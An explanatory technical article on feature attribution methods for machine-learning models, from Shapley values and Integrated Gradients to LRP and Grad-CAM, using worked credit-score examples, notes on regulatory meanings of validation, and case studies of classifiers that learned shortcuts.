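# Feature attribution for AI models in model selection, training, validation and live operation: uses, limits and regulatory expectations

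## What is a feature attribution, and what does it tell you?

A feature attribution assigns a number to each part of a model's input to represent how much that part contributed to the model's output. If a bank's model gives a loan application a low score, for example, the attribution might be minus 40 points for income and minus 60 for missed payments. Developers use these numbers to look for faults in a model, and the bank may give the applicant a version of them as the reasons for a refusal.

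A model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. Training on data sets its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A feature is one part of the input, such as a column in a table, a pixel or a word piece, though the analyst partly chooses what counts as one part. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes how LIME, a popular attribution method, scores patches of neighbouring pixels rather than single pixels. The output must be a single number, such as a price, a probability or, for a model that sorts photographs into many classes, the score of one class. The same photograph therefore has separate attributions for "cat" and "dog".

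An attribution also needs something to compare with. People judge a cause by imagining what would have happened without it, but a model needs an actual input to represent that absence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution only relative to a baseline, a reference input at which the prediction is ideally neutral, such as a black image for object recognition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including the average of the data, a sample of training records and a blurred copy of the image. Most attributions therefore show only how the difference between the model's output and the reference output divides among the features.

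### A score with two inputs

Suppose a lender computes

score = 200 + 4 × income − 30 × missed payments,

with income in thousands of euros. An applicant earns 30 and has missed three payments, which gives 230. The average applicant earns 40 and has missed one, which gives 330. The gap is −100, and anyone can divide it by hand. Income is 10 below the baseline and carries a weight of 4, so it contributes −40. Missed payments are 2 above the baseline at −30 each, so they contribute −60. Each contribution is the weight times the difference from the baseline, and the two add up to the gap. Sundararajan and colleagues call this adding-up property completeness.

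Lundberg and Lee give the same formula, with the average as baseline, for SHAP, their family of attribution methods, in the case of a linear model with independent features. (They print the model's bare constant, 200 in the lender's case, as the starting value. The sum comes out right only from the score of the average applicant, 330, unless the weighted averages happen to cancel.)

If the baseline is instead a typical approved applicant, who earns 55, has missed no payments and scores 420, the gap grows to −190, of which income accounts for −100 and missed payments for −90. Income was the smaller factor and is now the larger one, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The online textbook chapter *Shapley Values* shows the same effect in a random forest trained to predict the sex of penguins. For one male Adelie penguin, bill length contributed most to the prediction when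 the reference data included all penguins. When the data included only other Adelie penguins, body weight explained the prediction instead. Both attributions are correct for their respective comparisons, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret either one.

### When features interact

Reading contributions off the weights works because each input has the same effect per unit whatever the value of the other input. Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) use the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ as an example in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. When both inputs change from a baseline of 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 4. If x₁ changes first, it adds 1 and x₂ then adds 3. If x₂ changes first, it adds 1 and x₁ then adds 3. The contribution of x₁ can't be read off a single weight because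 its effect per unit is 1 + 2x₂, which varies with x₂.

The division needs a rule, and one candidate is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. It gives 2 to each input. Hiabu and colleagues show that, for a common version of SHAP, the rule amounts to giving each feature its own separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

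Equal sharing is a convention, and other reasonable conventions give different numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two of them on a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Their own method, Integrated Gradients, moves both inputs in a straight line from the baseline and records which one changes the output along the way. The first input is smaller all along the line, so it receives the whole contribution of 1. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because neither can raise the minimum until the other has moved. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, still find no consensus on what a correct explanation is, and Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask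 which method is correct.

There are limits, however, on how methods can divide the gap between features. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model depends on only one feature, every method that satisfies completeness and gives zero to unused features must assign the whole gap to that feature. If a method's attributions for a sum of models also equal the sum of its attributions for each model, then in any model that adds up separate effects, each feature must receive exactly its own effect. For a given baseline, methods with all these properties can therefore differ only in how they divide the interactions between features. Those differences may matter little in a nearly additive scoring model, but they usually matter in a deep network.

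Interactions can also produce a misleading attribution of zero. Hiabu and colleagues take the same function with both inputs standardised (mean 0, variance 1) and a correlation of 0.3 between them. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the SHAP value of x₁ is exactly 0. The model does use x₁ for this person, but the feature's separate effect (+0.4) and its half of the interaction (−0.4) cancel, and the SHAP value shows only their sum.

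### One prediction or many

All the attributions so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. A global attribution summarises local attributions across many predictions. Analysts usually calculate it by averaging the absolute local values, which ranks features by the typical size of their contribution. Averaging the signed values is of little use because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In a linear model with the average as baseline, for example, each feature's contributions average to zero over the data.

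Such a ranking can place a feature low even if it matters a lot to a few people. A feature that moves the score by 50 points for one applicant in a hundred, and by nothing for the rest, averages 0.5 points, so it ranks below a feature that moves everyone's score by 1 point. Hiabu and colleagues also use "global" in a stricter sense, to mean a full description of the model as a set of curves and surfaces, one for each feature and each interaction. This is more informative than a ranking, but people can only understand it if the model has few high-order interactions.

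### Three other questions

People often use attributions to answer questions they weren't meant for, especially what change would have altered the output. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a refused loan where income and loan amount have the largest weights in the attribution. The applicant still cannot tell whether changing one of them would be enough to get the loan, whether both must change, or whether even changing both would not be enough.

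The lender's score makes the difficulty concrete. The applicant has 230 points, with −40 from income and −60 from missed payments. Raising income to the average would give 270, reducing missed payments to the average would give 290, and doing both would give 330. What this means for the decision depends on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Which changes to the average would secure the loan? |
|---|---|
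| 260 | Either one |
| 280 | Missed payments only |
| 300 | Both together |
| 350 | Not even both |

The attribution is the same in all four rows. Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose explaining decisions by counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a set of inputs that would change the decision if they changed, with every input in the set needed for that change. At a pass mark of 280, the only such set is missed payments. Income is not included, even though its attribution is −40 points. They add that a decision often depends on more than the model's output. For example, a lender may accept an applicant with a high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough.

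The sign of a contribution also doesn't show which way to change the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, with a baseline of 0, completeness requires a contribution of +1, yet raising the input further does not change the output. The chapter *Shapley Values* also warns that a Shapley value is not the change in the prediction after removing the feature and retraining the model. The retrained model would have different weights and might well recover the same information from a correlated column.

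A feature attribution takes the model's weights as given, so it doesn't show which training examples shaped them. If the lender's −30 per missed payment came from wrongly labelled records, the −60 in the attribution would still be a correct account of the score, but you couldn't use it to trace the error to those records. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, class the study of how training examples influence a model as data attribution. The simplest method is to retrain the model without one example, see how the output changes, and repeat for every example. This takes so much computation that most practical methods approximate it.

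The third confusion, between what moved the model's output and what causes the outcome in the world, is probably the most dangerous. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates it with a simulation in which a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. Noise aside, a reading of 125 could come from a diabetic patient who ate nothing or a healthy one who ate 100 units. For a given glucose reading, a good predictor must therefore lower the probability of diabetes as the breakfast gets larger, and the Shapley values for high carbohydrate intake are indeed negative. Someone who read those values as causal effects would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

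Martin and Haufe conclude that attributions computed from data alone are unsuitable even for checking models. That seems too strong if the question is only what the predictor uses, because it does use breakfast, in that direction, and is right to. But their worry is reasonable, since a reviewer may see a medically absurd sign and reject a sound model. They propose supplying a diagram of what causes what and using it to compute the contributions, which gives carbohydrate no importance. Ordinary Shapley values cannot make that correction, because the data do not generally contain the diagram. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also adds causal knowledge. Janzing and colleagues had formally separated a model's inputs from the real-world features they stand for, and so ignored any dependencies among those features. The 2020 paper drops that separation and takes the causal relationships between the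 features into account.

The causes of a system's output are easy to study. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, anyone with access to the system can change an input, run it again and observe the new output. This shows which inputs affect the output, but not whether a rise in someone's income would make them more likely to repay a loan.

### Features inside a network

The word "feature" can cause confusion because researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks also use it for patterns that a network has learned to represent internally, such as a curve in an image or a topic in a text. These patterns are not parts of the input. Zhang and colleagues mark the distinction by using the term "component attribution" when the contributions belong to parts of the network (single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which are the units through which a language model passes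 information between positions in a text). A heat map over an X-ray shows which pixels contributed to the output, but not which neurons contributed or what they represent.

### The stages of a model's life, and two meanings of "validation"

An attribution belongs to one model with one set of weights, so it matters when in a model's life someone computes it. The draft PIC/S's *Annex 22*, on artificial intelligence in the manufacture of medicines, names a convenient sequence of stages. (PIC/S is a cooperation scheme of medicines inspectorates, and the annex is also a draft for the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice, or GMP. EMA, the European Medicines Agency, still had a group drafting it at the time of an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026.)

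- **Selection** is the choice of an algorithm or, in much current practice, of a pre-trained model that someone else has already trained.
- **Training** fits the weights to data.
- **Validation**, in the machine-learning sense, compares settings and versions during development.
- **Testing** measures the final model on data that played no part in its development.
- **Operation** is live use, with whatever monitoring goes with it.

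The PIC/S glossary follows machine-learning usage, where the validation dataset is the data developers use to decide how best to train the model. Bank supervisors use "validation" much more broadly. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other US regulators, describes model validation as an assessment of whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. The assessment covers the soundness of the design and a comparison of outputs with real outcomes, and it continues through monitoring once the model is in use.

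Machine-learning engineers validate a model before its final test, whereas banks use the results of that test as part of the evidence for validation. An engineer who reports that a model "did well in validation" may mean only that it beat the other candidates on the tuning data, but a bank examiner could take the same words to mean that a qualified reviewer has judged the whole model fit for its purpose. Using "validation data" for the engineer's sense and "model validation" for the bank's distinguishes the two.

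## How are feature attributions computed?

Attribution methods differ in what they need from the model. Some only run it on altered inputs and compare the outputs. Others need its gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. Some trace the output back through the layers of a neural network. In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey describe 25 attribution methods in a single mathematical notation and list the properties each one satisfies.

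A small credit score is enough to compare most of them:

f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab

Here a is 1 for an applicant with a steady income, and b is 1 for one with a clean repayment record. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term is an interaction that adds 6 points for someone who has both. The applicant has both, written (1, 1), and the baseline is a person with neither, (0, 0).

| Steady income (a) | Clean record (b) | Score |
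|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 |

The applicant scores 12 points more than the baseline, so completeness requires the contributions of a and b to add up to 12.

### Removing features

The most direct method, occlusion, replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls. Without the steady income, the applicant's score falls by 10 points to 12, and without the clean record it falls by 8 points to 14. These drops add up to 18 because each includes the interaction's 6 points, so occlusion counts them twice. Adding each feature to the baseline on its own instead gives 4 and 2, which leaves the interaction out entirely.

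The Shapley value avoids both errors by averaging over all orders in which the features can be added. If income comes first, it adds 4 points and the clean record then adds 8. If the record comes first, it adds 2 and income then adds 10. Income therefore contributes (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 and the record (8 + 2) / 2 = 5. The two contributions add up to 12, the full difference between 10 and 22, because the steps in each order do.

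For any number of features d, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features that exclude i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are ½. With three, the weights are ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each set of one and ⅓ for the set of two.

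Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four conditions together: completeness, a contribution of zero for a feature that never changes the output, equal contributions for interchangeable features, and linearity, meaning that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. Sarpong and Commey set out the proof, and the credit score shows how it works. By linearity, each term of the formula can be attributed separately and the results added. The term 4a doesn't depend on b, so all 4 points go to income. Likewise, the 2 points of 2b go to the record. In 6ab the two features are interchangeable, so each gets 3. The total attributions must therefore be 7 for income and 5 for the record.

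Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a different set of conditions. They treat an attribution as a simple additive model of the prediction,

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ

in which each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. They require g to match the model's output at the input itself and to give nothing to a missing feature. They also require consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

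The theorem assumes that v is already defined, but in practice the hard part is choosing what replaces the absent features. The credit example used a single baseline. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the expected output given the features that are present, then offer a simpler estimate that treats features as independent and fills in the absent ones from background data. Suppose that half of all customers have a clean record, but 80% of those with a steady income do. When only income is present, filling in the record from all customers gives an average score of 14 + 8 × 0.5 = 18, whereas filling it in from customers with a steady income gives 14 + 8 × 0.8 = 20.4. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) lists seven definitions of an absent feature, each of which produces its own Shapley values. A report that gives "the SHAP value of income" is therefore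 ambiguous unless it states the definition used.

An exact calculation needs v for every possible set of features. That means four values for the credit score but more than a million for 20 features, which Sarpong and Commey treat as roughly the practical limit. For models with more features, software can average over randomly drawn orders instead. The estimates are right on average, and their error shrinks as the number of orders grows. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, uses the trees' structure to calculate exact values much faster.

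### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME also removes features, but it obtains the contributions from a regression. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for a single prediction:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. These need not be the features that the model itself uses.
2. Make perturbed copies by switching off random parts. An absent word disappears and an absent patch turns grey.
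3. Run the model on each copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using at most K parts so that a person can read the result. Its coefficients are the attribution.

For the credit score, suppose LIME uses each of the four possible inputs once, with σ chosen so that the weight halves with every feature removed. The applicant has a weight of 1, the two inputs with one feature have ½ each, and the baseline has ¼. The best-fitting linear model is about 7.33 + 8a + 6b, so LIME gives income 8 points and the record 6. These add up to 14, although the true gap between the applicant and the baseline is 12. The fitted model also scores the applicant at 21.33 instead of 22, because no sum of two separate effects can reproduce the interaction.

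The result depends on σ. A very narrow neighbourhood gives values close to 10 and 8, the values that occlusion gives, because only the inputs nearest to the applicant count. A very wide one gives 7 and 5, but the fitted model misses the applicant's own score by 1.5 points.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. First, the parts of the input may be unable to represent what the model responds to. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches on and off cannot show that the tone is responsible. Second, the model may be too nonlinear for any linear model to fit, even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits on the perturbed copies and showing the result to the user, which would at least reveal the second problem.

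Lundberg and Lee showed how to make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, drops the limit on the number of parts and weights each copy by

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where M is the number of features, s is the number present in the copy, and C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, copies with one or three features present have a weight of ¼ and copies with two have ⅛. A nearly empty copy therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original.

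The original input and the baseline have infinite weight, so the linear model must match both exactly. For the credit score, the constant is therefore 10 and the contributions sum to 12. Contributions of 7 and 5 then fit the remaining two scores best. They predict 17 for income alone and 15 for the record alone, each 3 points too high.

Kernel SHAP usually works with a sample of the copies, so the individual contributions carry sampling error. The constraint makes them add up to the right total despite this error, so a correct total on a SHAP chart doesn't show that the software drew enough samples.

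### Following the gradient

If the model is differentiable, as most neural networks are almost everywhere, a computer can calculate the gradient for each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes. For the credit score, the gradients are 4 + 6b for income and 2 + 6a for the record, which come to 10 and 8 at the applicant's position. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's change from the baseline, here 1, gives the feature's contribution. When the baseline is zero, this method is called gradient × input. In this example it makes the same error as occlusion, with a total of 18, because both gradients include the full interaction at the applicant's position.

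The plain gradient can also be close to zero for an important feature. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but at x = 1 the gradient is only 0.034. A very confident classifier can behave the same way, since small changes to the evidence barely change its output.

Integrated Gradients solves this by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

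IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

Here t is the fraction of the way travelled. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both a and b equal t, so

- income: ∫₀¹ (4 + 6t) dt = 4 + 3 = 7
- clean record: ∫₀¹ (2 + 6t) dt = 2 + 3 = 5

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the line, the score is 10 + 6t + 6t², so its rate of change is 6 + 12t, which is the sum of the two expressions under the integrals. Integrating this rate over the whole line gives the total change in the score, which is 12.

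Integrated Gradients agrees with the Shapley value here because it also satisfies completeness and linearity, gives zero to unused features and treats symmetric features alike. These properties lead to the same term-by-term division of the credit score as before. The two methods also agree on any other formula whose interactions are plain products of different features.

If the interaction is 6a²b instead, the methods disagree. The four scores in the table stay the same, so the Shapley values remain 7 and 5. Integrated Gradients gives 8 and 4, because income is now squared and accounts for two thirds of the interaction's rise along the line. Since a and b can only be 0 or 1, the difference comes entirely from inputs that no applicant could have, such as half a steady income. That favours Shapley values for yes-or-no features. The comparison is less clear for images, because Shapley values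 depend on images that combine parts of the input with parts of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these combinations, which may look nothing like the training data, could distort the attributions.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Ten steps on the credit score give attributions of 7.3 and 5.3, a total of 12.6, which is 5% too high. Twenty steps halve the error. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to compare the total with the output gap and add steps if the two differ. This comparison tests the calculation, unlike in Kernel SHAP, because nothing forces the total to match the gap.

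The straight line is one possible path. Changing income completely and then the record gives 4 and 8, while the reverse order gives 10 and 2. Both results are complete, and their average is the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that path methods are the only ones that satisfy a short list of axioms, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later papers contain counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four replacement sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a defined class of methods. Integrated Gradients therefore still has a principled basis, but only for someone who accepts the class as well as the axioms.

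### Passing the output back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output and divides it among the units of the previous layer. It then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and continues until it reaches the input. Sarpong and Commey give the basic rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

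where Rⱼ is the share, or relevance, of unit j in the later layer, and zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to j. Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the contributions of the input features add up to the output itself rather than to its difference from a chosen baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues use two tiny networks to show a weakness of this approach. In both, ReLU is the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

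- network A: ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )
- network B: ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The networks return the same output for every input. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, that output is 1. In network A, the last unit receives 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, and the rule leaves out the constant. These amounts sum to 2, so the rule divides the relevance of 1 into 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. Network B subtracts 1 earlier, so its last unit receives 2 and −1. These sum to 1, so the rule divides the relevance into 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0), gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

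A method is implementation-invariant if it always gives identical attributions to models that compute the same function. Methods that use only the model's outputs, or only its gradients with respect to the input, automatically have this property. Sarpong and Commey classify LRP as invariant only under certain rules and architectures. The credit formula has no layers, so LRP can't attribute its output until someone builds a network that computes it, and the attributions could then depend on which network they build.

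The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative amounts nearly cancel. If a unit receives 3 and −2.99, for example, a relevance of 1 is split into 300 and −299. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator, which limits such values but loses a little of the total. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive amounts. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, so the name "LRP" alone does not fully specify the method. Sarpong and Commey note that the ε-rule reduces to gradient × input for networks that use ReLU and have no constants. DeepLIFT, a related method, propagates each unit's difference from a reference value, so its contributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output.

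### Heat maps from a late layer

Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, stops well before the pixels. Convolutional networks look for small patterns across a picture and store the results as grids of numbers, called activation maps, with one map for each pattern. *Grad-CAM*, the 2016 paper that introduced the method, uses the maps of the last convolutional layer (*Grad-CAM* (2016) also applies them to image captions and to questions about images). The calculation has three steps:

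1. Run the network and compute the gradient of one class's score with respect to every cell of every map.
2. Average the gradients over each map to obtain a single weight for that map.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative cells with zero.

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image and draws it as a heat map. Suppose one map has a value of 4 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, while another has a value of 3 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. The heat map shows the 2 but leaves the bottom right blank, so a viewer can't tell evidence against the class from irrelevant background.

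Grad-CAM's heatmap is also coarse. If the last layer has a 7 by 7 grid and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Averaging the gradients can also hide information. If a feature map's gradient is +1 in one half and −1 in the other, its weight is 0 and it drops out of the heatmap, although both halves affect the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, skips the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own gradient. Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness, so its colours do not represent fixed amounts in points or probability.

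### What access buys, and what completeness guarantees

| Method | Access needed | What the contributions add up to | Credit score (income, record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | No fixed total | 10, 8 |
| Shapley values, Kernel SHAP | Outputs | The output gap | 7, 5 |
| LIME | Outputs | No fixed total with its usual weights | 8, 6 (with the weights above) |
| Gradient × input | Gradients | The output gap if the model is linear | 10, 8 |
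| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | The output gap, apart from step error | 7, 5 |
| LRP | Weights and values of every layer | The output, apart from any loss under the ε-rule | Needs a network |
| Grad-CAM | Values and gradients of one late layer | No fixed total | Needs an image network |

A company that rents a model through an online interface can usually use only methods that need only the model's outputs. Even with the model's files, some methods are unsuitable. Integrated Gradients doesn't suit a decision tree, for example, because the tree's output moves in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The access SHAP needs depends on the version. Kernel SHAP needs only outputs, TreeSHAP needs the trees, and Deep SHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT, needs the inside of the network.

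Of the 25 methods in Sarpong and Commey's comparison, 12 always satisfy completeness, four do so under certain conditions and nine do not. Some of the entries depend on how the method is applied. For instance, Sarpong and Commey list LIME as always giving a non-zero contribution to a feature that alone accounts for a change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues disagree, because LIME might sample only a region where the output is flat. Their objection holds if the perturbed copies differ only slightly from the original, but not if LIME switches a feature all the way to its baseline value.

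Completeness matters most when people use the model's numerical output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer could reasonably expect the listed factors to account for the whole price. Completeness also rules out the double counting that gave 18 points for a gap of 12. But it constrains only the total. For the credit score, contributions of 7 and 5, 4 and 8, or 12 and 0 all add up to the gap, so completeness alone can't show that a division is reasonable.

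Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a method satisfies completeness and linearity and assigns zero to unused features, its attributions equal the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the size of the remainder is bounded by an amount that depends on how sharply the model curves. They suggest that such methods may therefore share known problems of gradient × input, such as a tendency to trace edges in an image whatever the network has learned. The bound is loose for a strongly curved network, so the result is a reason for caution but does not prove that all these methods fail.

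Their alternative keeps linearity but drops completeness. In its simplest form, it holds one feature at its actual value and averages the output over all values of the others between 0 and 1. For the credit score, that gives 18 for income and 17 for the record. Each number can be clearly interpreted as an average score, but the two no longer add up to the applicant's 12 points.

### Averaging local values into a global ranking

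The credit score also shows what a global ranking by average absolute contribution leaves out. It has four kinds of applicant, with these Shapley values against the baseline (0, 0):

| Applicant | Income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income only | 4 | 0 |
| Clean record only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 7 | 5 |

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, income averages 2.75 points and the record 1.75. If instead 10% of applicants have only a steady income, 60% have only a clean record and 30% have both, the averages are 2.5 for income and 2.7 for the record. The ranking reverses even though the model and the baseline are the same. A global ranking depends on the population as well as the model, so a bank that takes over another lender's model can't assume that the old ranking holds for its own customers.

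The average also doesn't show the interaction. A lender with the purely additive score 10 + 5.5a + 3.5b would get the same averages, 2.75 and 1.75, from the evenly mixed population, but a steady income without a clean record is worth 5.5 points at that lender and 4 at the other. If some contributions are negative, removing the signs also breaks completeness, because the averages no longer add up to the average output gap. A chart of the individual values, with one point for each applicant, shows both the signs and the spread.

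A feature with a large average absolute SHAP value moves the model's output, but may not make it more accurate. SAGE, a global method that Sarpong and Commey include as a borderline case, applies the Shapley formula to the model's prediction error instead of its output, so it measures how much each feature contributes to performance over a dataset. If a model relies heavily on a column of noise, that column could rank high by average absolute SHAP value and low under SAGE.

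SP-LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, selects a small set of predictions whose explanations cover the important features with little repetition. A person then reads those explanations one by one instead of relying on an average. This preserves the detail of each case, but the reviewer will miss any fault that affects only predictions outside the set.

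## How can attribution help to choose a pre-trained model?

Developers often adapt a pre-trained model to their own task, which takes far less data than training a new one. Comparing candidates' accuracy on a test set may not be enough to choose between them, because two models can score similarly even when one uses a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but is irrelevant to the task. If the test data contain the same pattern, the shortcut raises the test score, and the model fails only on data without the pattern. An attribution can reveal the shortcut earlier because it shows which parts of the input led to the correct answers.

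In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics to summarise small local patterns. The other was a pre-trained neural network that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the benchmark's categories. Average precision for horses, which measures how well a model ranks photographs with a horse above the others, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Based on these scores, someone who needed only a horse detector would have had little reason to prefer either.

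LRP heat maps revealed a difference between the two classifiers. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, whereas the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a small copyright tag there, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

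The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and for a shipwreck on land there was strong evidence against "boat". Whether this reliance on water is a fault depends on the use. It might do no harm in a harbour camera, but it would in a dry dock, where boats are out of the water.

### Sorting heat maps into groups

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, and a reviewer can easily miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which sorts them automatically:

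1. Compute an LRP heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heat maps to a common size and shape.
3. Group similar heat maps with spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups in data.
4. Use the gaps between the eigenvalues that the clustering produces to judge how many distinct groups there are, and show those groups to a person.

For the horse class, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two groups contained the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs.

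SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that had passed the horse test. The shortcut came from how the researchers had prepared the images, not from the photographs themselves. The network accepts only square images, so they had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected the network's output.

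### Models trained without labels

Today the candidates are often foundation models, which learn from large collections of mostly unlabelled data and serve many applications. Such a model may have no class score to attribute. It returns a list of numbers for each image, called a representation or embedding, and the user trains a small classifier on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024 preprint; article published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues instead attributed the similarity between two representations.

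The researchers examined four models. CLIP learned to match internet images with their accompanying texts, and PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give similar representations to two altered crops of the same picture. For comparison, they added a network of the same design (ResNet50) trained on labelled images.

The similarity of two images is the dot product of their representations: multiply the corresponding numbers and add up the results. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides this similarity among pairs of parts, one from each image:

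BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Here Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, and ⊗ multiplies every contribution in the first image by every contribution in the second. Suppose that for one X-ray this number is 4, of which LRP attributes 3 to a printed label and 1 to the lungs. For a second X-ray it is 5, with 4 from the label and 1 from the lungs. Together they add 4 × 5 = 20 to the similarity. The two labels account for 12 of this, the first label and the second lungs for 3, the first lungs and the second label for 4, and the two pairs of lungs for only 1. Doing the same for every number in the representation and adding the results gives the full attribution.

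The similarity that PubMedCLIP computed between pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients came from text-like annotations on the images. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity score drew on a text logo in the corner, while SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' scores came from the truck. In photographs of people holding fish, all three general-purpose models responded to the person (CLIP to the face, SimCLR and Barlow Twins to the body), while the network trained with labels responded to the fish.

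Kauffmann and colleagues trace these habits mainly to the training methods. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption, and a person in the centre of a photograph is often enough to recognise two crops as parts of the same picture. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different data, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

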